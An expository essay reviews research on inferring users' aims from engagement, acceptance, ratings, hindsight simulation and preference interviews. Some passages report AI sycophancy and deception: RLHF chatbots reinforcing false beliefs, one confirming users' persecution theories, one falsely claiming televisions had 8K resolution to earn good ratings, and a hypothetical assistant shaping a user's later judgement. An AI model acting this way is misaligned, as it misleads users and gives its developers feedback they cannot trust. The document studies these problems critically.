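An assistant also learns from how its user responds to help. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, simulated a self-driving car whose passenger has asked to go to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. At each step the car proposes a move, and the passenger either allows it or takes the wheel, which takes some effort. The car doesn't know how steeply the passenger discounts the future or how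 much they dislike taking over, so it starts with a range of possibilities and rules some out after each response.

With a strongly biased passenger, the result depends on how much effort taking over requires. If it requires very little, the passenger always stops for doughnuts and the car can't help. If it requires a lot, the passenger never takes over and the car takes the shortest route. In between, the passenger takes over near the doughnut shop on the first few trips. The car then learns to turn off earlier and take a route around the shop that is two steps longer. The passenger accepts this because saving two steps isn't worth the effort of taking over.

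The impossibility result does not apply to the car because it is given the passenger's preference for vegan food over doughnuts at the start and has to learn only the bias. An assistant that was given the researcher's aim of finishing her draft could learn from her refusals in the same way, but it would first need a source for that aim. The simulated passengers also behave exactly as the model assumes, which real people would not.

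Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred a reward function and how far ahead people plan from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Letting the planning distance vary with the situation raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for crossing and from 63% to 72% for overtaking. The inferred distances also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect real differences between people.

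Better prediction does not prove that the inferred aims are right, since the bad explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof predict behaviour perfectly. Kim and colleagues separate aims from foresight by assuming that the same reward function applies however far ahead a person looks. Their participants were also playing games with a score, so the researchers had a good idea of what people were trying to do.

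Researchers have also applied these methods to language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with several possible flaws in its decision-making: discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and occasionally choosing at random. Researchers can at least compare the inferred preferences with the ones the model's developers meant it to have, but they usually have no such reference for a human user.

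## Engagement, acceptance, approval and later judgement as training signals

Unlike the simulated car, a real assistant has to learn its user's aims. The most plentiful evidence of those aims is how the user responds to its help. The table lists four responses that the researcher's assistant could learn from.

| Signal | What the assistant would record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | how long she stays with what it opened | that evening |
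| Acceptance | whether she takes up a suggestion | within seconds |
| Approval | whether she rates the help well | when she has finished with it |
| Later judgement | whether she is glad of it, knowing the consequences | after the deadline |

The longer an assistant waits, the more its user knows about what the help was worth, but the less data it gets.

### Engagement

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a platform that cared only about making its users happy would still hold them longer than they would like if it judged their happiness by how long they stayed. On their account, the problem does not depend on advertising, which people often blame for it.

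They treat a user as two selves. The forward-looking self gets something of value from each item, such as a video, until it has had enough. The impulsive self wants one more item whenever the last one was tempting, as people do with potato chips, and when it does, the user watches another whatever the forward-looking self would prefer. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it is still interested.
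- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The part of a session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by v − W. After that she stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps wanting another, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. So on average

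session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues use the utility of the user's forward-looking self, which they assume represents the user. This self also decides whether to open the feed, and doesn't open it if it expects the total utility to be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more compulsive and changes nothing else.

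| Pull of one more item (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the user quits. The platform would see her sessions double in length and then lose her without warning, which may be why some of the heaviest social media users suddenly delete their accounts.

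The platform can't observe the values in the utility column, and session length is a poor substitute for them. Raising p to 0.5 lengthened sessions from five items to six. Better content that held the user's interest a little longer (q = 5/6, with p still at 0) would also have lengthened them to six, but with a utility of 6 instead of 4.

A full record of session lengths wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose two feeds have items worth 4 each, with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 on the first, and q at 0.5 and p at 0.8 on the second. Both produce the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of six items, because the two parts of a session add up to the same total in either order. But users of the first feed want five of the six items and get a utility of 14, while users of the second want two and get a utility of 2.

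Engagement is still a good guide for some kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content available is worse for users than the best content, it must be more compulsive, hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, or both. An example of the second fault is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

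It follows that engagement is fairly safe if nothing on the platform is very compulsive and everything is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds a, and the value of every item is within b of some typical value v₀, then a platform that maximises engagement costs its users at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the average session length with the content that is best for them. With a and b both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most 0.61 out of a utility of roughly 5. If a is 0.5, the limit rises to 2.55.

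Compulsive content isn't always bad, since people often enjoy what tempts them. Suppose raising p also raises the value of each item, from 2 to 2 + 0.8p. Utility then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5 before it falls. A platform that kept maximising engagement would pass this peak and stop only at about p = 0.9, where utility has fallen to 0.

A platform could learn how compulsive its content is by adding breaks to feeds and seeing whether people watch less. Passive observation can't reveal this. Some platforms let users add reminders to take a break to their feeds. In the model, a break is an item that has no value or pull and leaves the user's interest unchanged. If one item in ten is a break, users of the feed with p = 0.8 watch about 7.3 videos instead of 9, and their utility rises from 1 to 1.9. Users of the feed with no pull still watch five videos, but their utility falls from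 5 to 4.4 because the breaks waste their time. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying a small number of users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and compulsive.

This model, like the earlier one in which people start a session deliberately and continue on impulse, fits the man who scrolls in bed better than it fits the researcher, because its users never open a feed that they expect to leave them worse off. Opening the feed is the only decision that their forward-looking self always controls. SleepWalk, the program that carries out LongNAP's forecasts, would take that decision away by starting the videos itself.

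Engagement with the assistant itself is even harder to interpret. If the researcher exchanges thirty messages with it about the second reviewer's comments, the assistant may be helping her think, or it may be failing to answer a question it could have answered in one message.

### Acceptance

A proactive assistant can also learn from whether its user takes up what it offers. This is a natural signal for a program whose worst habit is interrupting people. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe an assistant that speaks up only if the user is likely enough to accept. It estimates the probability that she needs help at this moment (need) and the probability that she would accept an offer (accept), and it makes the offer if

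accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + need × C_FN)

C_FA is the penalty for a false alarm, an offer the user doesn't want, and C_FN is the penalty for failing to offer help she does want. If the two penalties are equal and she certainly needs help, the assistant offers it when she is at least 50% likely to accept. If there is only a 25% chance that she needs help, she must be at least 80% likely to accept. When the assistant's first estimate is close to the threshold, it makes a second one using slower, more compute-intensive reasoning.

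Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life. Three large language models, rather than the users, voted on whether help was needed and likely to be accepted. On a sample of 229 events, their verdicts agreed with those of seven volunteers 89% of the time. By this standard, 23% of PRISM's offers were false alarms, compared with 52% of GPT-4o's, and PRISM still offered help in 99% of the cases that called for it.

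Many offers of help involve no temptation. Fu and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose automated tests start failing during a delicate change. If she accepts help with the tests, she almost certainly wants it.

The researcher's acceptances are less trustworthy. In the earlier made-up example, she watches videos on 73% of evenings if the assistant offers them and writes on 28% if it offers the draft. If these are her acceptance probabilities, an assistant with a threshold of 50% offers the videos and keeps quiet about the draft. With a threshold of 25%, it offers both. No threshold makes it offer only the draft, because at eight o'clock she really is more likely to accept the videos.

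PRISM's estimate of need doesn't solve this, because it describes the moment and so is the same for both offers. An assistant that estimated need separately for each offer could do better. Suppose it put her need for the videos at 10% and for the draft at 90%, and treated a missed chance to help as three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would then be 77% for the videos and 27% for the draft, so it would offer only the draft. But estimating need for each offer is the hard part. If the assistant learned these estimates from her past acceptances, they would favour the videos again.

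Acceptance also depends on when the assistant asks. A user might accept an offer of a draft in the morning and dismiss it at eight that evening. An assistant that records only the evening answer will gradually learn to stop mentioning the draft. Asking in the morning wouldn't help a consultant who would accept a half-finished slide deck at either time.

### Approval

Most chatbots have learned partly from people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers or rate single ones. Developers train a preference model to predict these judgements, then train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly. A rating carries more information than an acceptance because the user has seen the help before she judges it, though she usually hasn't seen its results.

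A model trained this way can learn that agreement and flattery earn good ratings, and become sycophantic. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that leading models approve of users' bad behaviour far more often than other people do, and that models trained with RLHF are about 40% more likely to reinforce a false belief than models trained without it. In a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, people who had discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to resolve it.

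The best evidence on how users rate help that may harm them comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which mostly uses data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it leads a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They could rarely see what people did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An automated system classified 1.5 million conversations without showing the researchers the raw text.

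Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations that could seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The chatbot told some users that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". Others had it write every message they sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and this was true for all three kinds of disempowerment.

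Ratings followed a different pattern when there were signs that harm had actually happened. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't fit their values. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance by saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had taken on false beliefs. This would make sense if people mark an assistant down for harm they have noticed, since someone who has come to believe a false conspiracy theory doesn't realize that the chatbot misled them.

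These results are limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. In some of the conversations that show regret, the user had already told the chatbot it had let them down, so a low rating is no surprise. Some of the high ratings may also be deserved. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can defer to someone else without losing anything, and a shy person who asks for a script might endorse having one.

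It is also unclear how much of this bias ends up in a finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't make the chosen ones much more or much less disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce the bias found in users' ratings, but it did little to correct it either.

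A classroom experiment shows how easily people misjudge help they have just used. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave maths tutors built on GPT-4 to students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops.

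Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, students' common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
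| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no clear difference) |

If practice scores had been the training signal, both versions of the assistant would have looked very successful. The students' opinions would have been no better a signal. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't.

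GPT Base probably hurt students' learning because they relied on it for answers instead of working through the practice problems. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues considered whether the model had misled students, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its reasoning mistakes on a practice problem had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. If reliance was the cause, a more accurate model would not have helped, because it would have raised practice scores further and given students even less reason to work anything out.

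FutureEd reports that a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Other experiments have found that students learn more with AI, so the effect probably depends on the tool and the task. But the students' opinions matter more for judging training signals than the size of the effect. The students gave their opinions at the end of the session, after the exam, and were still wrong. They had no way of knowing how they would have done without the chatbot. A person needs to know the consequences of help to judge it well, and may still not know them later.

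### Ratings with the consequences in view

A rating given straight after a conversation includes a forecast, because the user has to guess how things will turn out. Her guess rests partly on what the assistant has just told her, so an assistant can earn a better rating by making her too hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to remove this temptation by showing people the consequences before asking for a rating. Real consequences are slow to arrive and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and it works like this:

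1. A user, real or simulated, talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A separate AI model, the world model, simulates what follows, for example that the television lacks the resolution the user asked for.
3. The user, or a model standing in for her, rates the conversation in the light of that outcome.
4. Training makes highly rated conversations more likely.

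The world model doesn't receive the assistant's words as input, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by describing it favorably. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. They are right that the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the user about such errors, but it can still learn to give bad advice because of them. If the world model wrongly predicted that an evening of videos leaves people refreshed and productive, the assistant would learn to suggest videos without being dishonest.

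Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products and the shopper couldn't. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something that didn't meet her requirement scored −1. If the product did meet it, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. As ordinary RLHF training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the RLHS chatbot said that none did.

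These training runs used a language model in place of human raters. Liang and colleagues then had each of 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, both before and after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
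| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they gave almost the same ratings to a chatbot that helped them and one that misled them. The benefit of RLHS also carried over to other tasks, though the improvement was small on a standard test of sycophancy. The RLHS version scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings (lower is better).

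Shopping is a favourable case for RLHS because the experimenters gave each shopper a requirement, and a television either meets it or doesn't. For the researcher, the world model would have to simulate five evenings, her reaction to each suggestion, the state of the revisions on Friday and how she would feel about all of it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold in stages will need more elaborate simulation. The simulated researcher's verdict on Saturday would also depend on the world model's assumptions about her values, and those values are what the assistant was supposed to learn.

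### Learning from whether people come back

A platform can get a slower verdict without asking anyone, by watching whether people return. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that a session which gave someone real value makes her more likely to come back for a long time, while a merely tempting one brings her back soon or not at all. They model the rate at which a user opens the app as

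rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is how often she would open it anyway, the sum runs over her past sessions, and s is the time since each one. On average, a session triggers α₁ further visits through its temptation and α₂ through its usefulness, and both numbers depend on what she saw. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, with temptation fading faster.

In their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If a session was equally tempting and useful, temptation is at first four times as strong a reason to return. If time is measured in days, usefulness is five times as strong as temptation one day later. This difference in timing lets a statistician separate the two, which Kleinberg and colleagues showed can't be done from session lengths. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a statistician with enough data can recover a user's tastes of both kinds, provided that the two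 pulls fade at different rates and the user has seen a wide enough variety of items.

In tests of the method on simulated users, recommendations chosen for their estimated usefulness reached the highest utility the simulation allowed. Recommendations chosen for temptation and usefulness combined, as a stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half that utility once the two conflicted even slightly. When the pull of temptation and the pull of usefulness faded at the same rate, the method could no longer distinguish them.

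The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which makes the method more practical but less personal.

A more basic worry is that people may return out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave long-term addiction out of their model, and they accept that a person may keep coming back although her long-term goals go unmet. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return generally go together, so return may well be a better signal than engagement for an average user. But it would fail for the people in the examples who most need help. The researcher has opened videos most evenings for months and the consultant has reopened her laptop every night for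 a year, and the model would count both habits as lasting satisfaction.

Judging an assistant by return visits can also underrate good help. Once the researcher submits her revisions, she has no reason to open the draft again, so an assistant that helped her finish in three evenings would get fewer return visits than one that let the job drag on.

### Delay, unclear causes and convenient memories

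According to the 2026 position paper, developers should train chatbots on whether users reach their goals and have fewer regrets. This is difficult in practice for one person with one assistant because there is so little such data. LongNAP gets a score for about every two minutes of activity. If the researcher is at her computer from eight to eleven on five evenings, it gets about 450 scores, while she meets or misses only one deadline.

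When the result does arrive, it is hard to know what caused it. She may have finished because the assistant opened the draft on Tuesday, or because a co-author rang her on Wednesday. The assistant could test this by opening the draft on some evenings, chosen at random, and doing nothing on others. But if its help raises her chance of writing from 20% to 28%, it would need about 440 evenings of each kind, or nearly two and a half years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Her habits would probably change in that time. A company with a million users could run the experiment in one night, but it would learn only the effect on the average user, who may not procrastinate.

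People also revise their memories to suit themselves. If the researcher watched videos on Wednesday, it is more comfortable to decide by Saturday that she needed the rest, and sometimes that will be true. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on false beliefs, some of them by ending relationships, expressed no regret. An assistant she is still using on Saturday could encourage the more comfortable view by telling her how hard she had been working. The assistant in RLHS can't influence the later judgement this way, because the simulation is separate from the conversation, but a real assistant would have days to do so.

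Even an honest later judgement can reward luck, as when a user's editor happens to extend her deadline. Asking her about many evenings averages out luck but not rationalisation, which biases her judgement in the same direction every time. To counter rationalisation, the assistant would do better to record on Sunday what she hopes to have done by Friday, and ask her on Saturday to compare that with what she did.

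Later judgements are scarce, so it makes sense to use them to check the plentiful signals, much as Kleinberg and colleagues would use a small survey to decide how far to trust engagement. Each week, the assistant could pick a few accepted suggestions at random and ask the researcher whether she is glad she accepted them. If, after some months, she was glad of 19 out of 20 accepted calendar fixes but only 6 out of 20 accepted videos, the assistant could keep treating her acceptance as a sign of what she wants for calendar fixes, but not for videos.

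## Asking users what they value

Learning from the researcher's verdicts on past suggestions takes months. Her assistant could instead ask her on Sunday what she wants from the week, and she would say she wants to finish the revisions. That answer is true and useful, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether to open the draft on Wednesday if she has a headache, or whether half an hour of videos after a day of teaching counts as a lapse.

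When people describe what they want, they leave out whatever they haven't thought of. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap. In the study, people described the social media feeds they wanted. One person who asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours got a feed mostly about soccer because they hadn't said which sports they meant. Another asked for news of "my community" without saying where that was.

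The gap exists even when people have no reason to flatter themselves. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people to write down rules for recognising a valid email address. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". This was probably an oversight, not an attempt to describe an ideal self.

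The researcher's answer is open to a second kind of error because she is also describing herself. Popowski and colleagues cite the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan for the best case and overlook what could go wrong. On Sunday she pictures five clear evenings and assumes she will feel on Wednesday as she does now. She may also describe the person she would like to be, who never needs an evening off. More detailed questions help with oversights but may do little about an idealised answer, since she can idealise the details too.

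### From an interview to a ranking

Popowski and colleagues developed the method that Shaikh and colleagues suggest for aligning LongNAP. Their interviewer, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, helps people design a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users create their own. The user writes a short description of the feed, and the interviewer then asks about it in three stages.

The first stage is about purpose. The interviewer might ask whether a post should mainly break news, give practical advice or offer analysis. The second is about relevance, including borderline topics, so someone who wants posts about food has to decide whether kitchen gadgets and restaurant gossip count. In the third, on quality, the user says what tone and framing they like, including how sharp the jokes may be, and what they want to avoid.

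The interviewer asks one question at a time and usually offers examples. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential, and the model checks whether it has learned enough to move on. At the end it writes a specification, which the user can correct.

One participant began with two sentences asking for unbiased, well-sourced news. The interview produced about a page of instructions for a language model to score posts from 0 to 1. A short, sourced summary of American politics with some background scores at least 0.8. A factual post with a link but little background scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and a rumour presented as fact scores 0. Posts overloaded with statistics get lower scores.

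The system then uses a broad filter to remove irrelevant posts before scoring the rest for quality. When Popowski and colleagues combined these steps, posts on topics a user had ruled out could still score highly because they satisfied the user's other wishes.

An assistant could interview the researcher in the same way. It would first ask what her evenings are for this week, then which kinds of help she wants, and then how and when she wants them. In the second or third stage, it could ask about the headache.

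### What the feed trial found

Popowski and colleagues tested the interview with 400 people in the United States. Everyone first described a feed without help, which served as the baseline. Half then had the interview, while the others wrote a second description by themselves, with instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it and what to leave out. The system built two feeds for each person from the same set of Bluesky posts. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed and said which feed they preferred.

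| | Interview | Structured self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the baseline | 29% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their baseline feeds, and disliked 22% compared with 28%. The written instructions made no clear difference. Many people who got them wrote nearly the same description again, and some said they didn't know what to write. So answering specific questions seems to help people more than receiving a list of things to think about. The interview was no more mentally demanding than the written version, and people found it slightly less frustrating.

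Still, about half of those interviewed did not prefer the resulting feed. Many who preferred the baseline complained that the interview feed was too narrow, and one called it "extremely repetitive". This was partly because the feed drew on at most 20,000 posts, and often too few of them met a long list of requirements. Someone who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after the interview because the other requirements diluted the main one.

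The specifications could also be stricter than the answers they were based on. The sports fan named four leagues and marked them as "preferred", not "essential", but the specification excluded all posts about other leagues. This fan was delighted with the result. Others may have answered a question only because the interviewer asked it, and Popowski and colleagues warn that a system can put too much weight on such answers. An assistant that did so would treat "I want to work on the draft" as an order for every evening, including the evening when the user had a headache.

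Oddly, people who had been interviewed gave lower ratings to both of their feeds. For posts in the baseline feeds, the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great among people who had not been interviewed. Within the interviewed group, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as great for posts in the new feed as for posts in the baseline. Together, these figures imply that people who were never interviewed liked their baseline feeds about as much as interviewed people liked their new ones. A company that compared the two groups' average ratings would conclude that the interviews had no benefit.

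Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by getting them to think harder about what they wanted. If that is right, the lower ratings are probably closer to what people would endorse on reflection, and the higher ones came from people who hadn't yet noticed what was missing. But the interview may only have made people fussier for a short time. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it took place in a single session of about 40 minutes.

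For the same reason, the trial measured only how much people liked the feeds on the spot, not whether they were glad of them after a week's use. A person who specified calm local news might still open the ordinary feed late at night. Popowski and colleagues add that people may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it, and that very specific preferences may not last.

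### Choosing from a list of values

An assistant could also ask about values in general and work out their implications itself. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, do this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, the set behind the survey of X users described earlier. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and a post's total is

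score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v₁ is the post's score on the first value and w₁ is the user's weight for it. A post that strongly expresses caring gets 6 points from a user who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 from a user who gives it −1.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 62% of the time. People find it harder to check whether a feed reflects their values as they express more of them.

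The researchers also compared the sliders with the questionnaire for the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values. The average correlation was only 0.39. This needn't mean that anyone was insincere, since a person can value achievement without wanting to read about other people's promotions. But an assistant can't use a personality questionnaire to determine what someone wants from a particular service.

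Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer a much longer list. They collected 145 values from six existing systems, dropped those that a single post can't express, and merged those that tended to appear together, which left 78. Users raise or lower the weight of any value they like, and a browser extension reorders their X feed within about ten seconds. In a study of 257 people, the values users most wanted to see more of included knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. Being cheerful also got a high average weight, so people weren't only asking for self-improvement.

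The values people reported depended on which values they could choose from. People limited to a single value system gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library of 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think the second group used more specific values, such as tolerance and broad-mindedness, to express the same thing more precisely. This is plausible, and ten of the twelve people they interviewed preferred the full library. But the difference is also a reason not to take any one weight literally. An endorsed preference should stay the same when the question is worded differently, and an assistant that had asked only about equality could not tell whether this one did.

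A list of a user's values is a poor guide to what they would endorse doing on a particular evening. The researcher and the consultant who reopens her laptop at nine might give identical answers to the questionnaire, ranking achievement near the top and pleasure lower. An assistant that ranked its suggestions by those weights would suggest work to both, though the consultant would endorse rest.

### Questions that follow from the last answer

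Li and colleagues, whose participant changed course on email addresses, had GPT-4 think up the questions. They treat elicitation as a trade-off, in which a good method keeps

α × effort + β × mismatch

as small as possible. Effort is the time and thought that the user spends, mismatch is how far the model's choices differ from the ones the user would make, and α and β set how much each matters. A perfect specification that took a week to write would score badly.

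The study tested three kinds of question: a concrete case invented by the model for the user to judge, a yes-or-no question, and an open question. 388 people spent up to five minutes either answering questions like these or describing their preferences by an older method, such as writing a paragraph or labelling examples. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases.

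The model's questions led to better predictions than people's written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the information arrived. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic, although the difference for the loaf of bread could have been chance. For email addresses, predictions based on people's written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information.

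Invented cases look especially useful for the researcher. The assistant could ask her: "It's eight o'clock, you've taught until seven and your head hurts. Should I open the draft?" She can answer in two seconds, and she would probably never have thought to mention the situation herself.

Asking people questions could change their views. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had talked to the model with those of people who hadn't, and found no such effect. In the feed interviews, however, participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions and sometimes pasted them in as answers. Popowski and colleagues accept that suggestions shape preferences as well as elicit them, and recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. If the researcher's assistant proposes "no videos before ten" and she replies "sure", the assistant has learned very little about what she values.

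*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to ask better questions and evaluating them by how well the answers let a system reconstruct a user's true profile. This works best for users who already have a settled profile.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that people often form their preferences while thinking about them. In their system, the user watches examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and says what is wrong or right with each. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user responds to these, and starts again if they have changed their mind. The system then looks for the example it is least sure about. If it puts the probability that the user would approve at p, its uncertainty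 is

U = 1 − |p − (1 − p)|

so an example at 60% has an uncertainty of 0.8 and one at 95% has an uncertainty of 0.1. It asks about the most uncertain example and adds the answer to the conversation. A language model that has read the whole conversation then judges new behaviour on the user's behalf.

In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in an agent that picks apples among its neighbours' orchards. In another, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act in moral dilemmas. The system's judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version that collected comments on examples without the reflective conversation. Blair and colleagues measured accuracy on 50 cases that participants judged right after the conversation, so part of the gain may come from people sticking to a rule they had just put into words.

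### Asking about choices that mattered

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) found in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that people asked about their values tend to reply with goals, rules or slogans. Answers such as "freedom" or "family" give an AI system almost nothing to act on. The paper instead defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that matter only for getting the choice made. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants a place that is open and where the two can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value under this definition.

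Their chatbot, built on GPT-4, therefore asks people what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If someone answers with a rule, it asks what good the rule protects. If that doesn't work, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire who does. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to. In a conversation about abortion, for example, "freedom" might become a question an adviser can use, such as whether the person could take steps that would affirm her autonomy.

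In a trial with 500 Americans, 97% of participants arrived at a values card, including some who had started from a slogan, and 89% felt well represented by the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Participants also read stories GPT-4 had written about people who had moved from one value to another, and voted on whether each person had become wiser. A change counted as wiser if the new value clarified what the old one was really about, or balanced it against something else that mattered. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect these stories.

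Participants in the trial were asked how a chatbot should answer other people, such as a parent whose ten-year-old ignores his homework and spends all his time at the computer. People may be stricter with someone else's son than with themselves. Whether people feel represented by a card is also a weak test, because they would also feel represented by one that flattered them.

Even so, this method seems the best suited of these to the consultant. If asked about her plans for tonight, she will say that she wants to get ahead on tomorrow's slides, but if asked about an evening in the past year that she was glad of, she may describe one when she left the laptop shut and talked to her sister for two hours. The second question makes her look back, which she would have to do to find out that she endorses rest. The prompt about an admired person is riskier for someone like her, because if she admires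 a colleague who never stops working, it will lead her back to an ideal self.

### Asking after watching

An assistant that already has a record of the user's behaviour can propose an answer and let her correct it. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built such a system, Tempo, in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* The user first answers twelve questions on topics such as her roles, routines and sources of stress. Tempo then monitors her screen and groups what she does into four levels, from single clicks up to "strivings", the long-term pursuits that link many activities.

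For the first author, a student far from home, Tempo grouped classical music videos, food orders and election news into one activity, managing homesickness. It linked this with research into health monitoring for family members and inferred a striving to preserve family ties and cultural identity while living abroad. The user can rewrite any of these guesses, and Tempo treats the edits as constraints on later ones.

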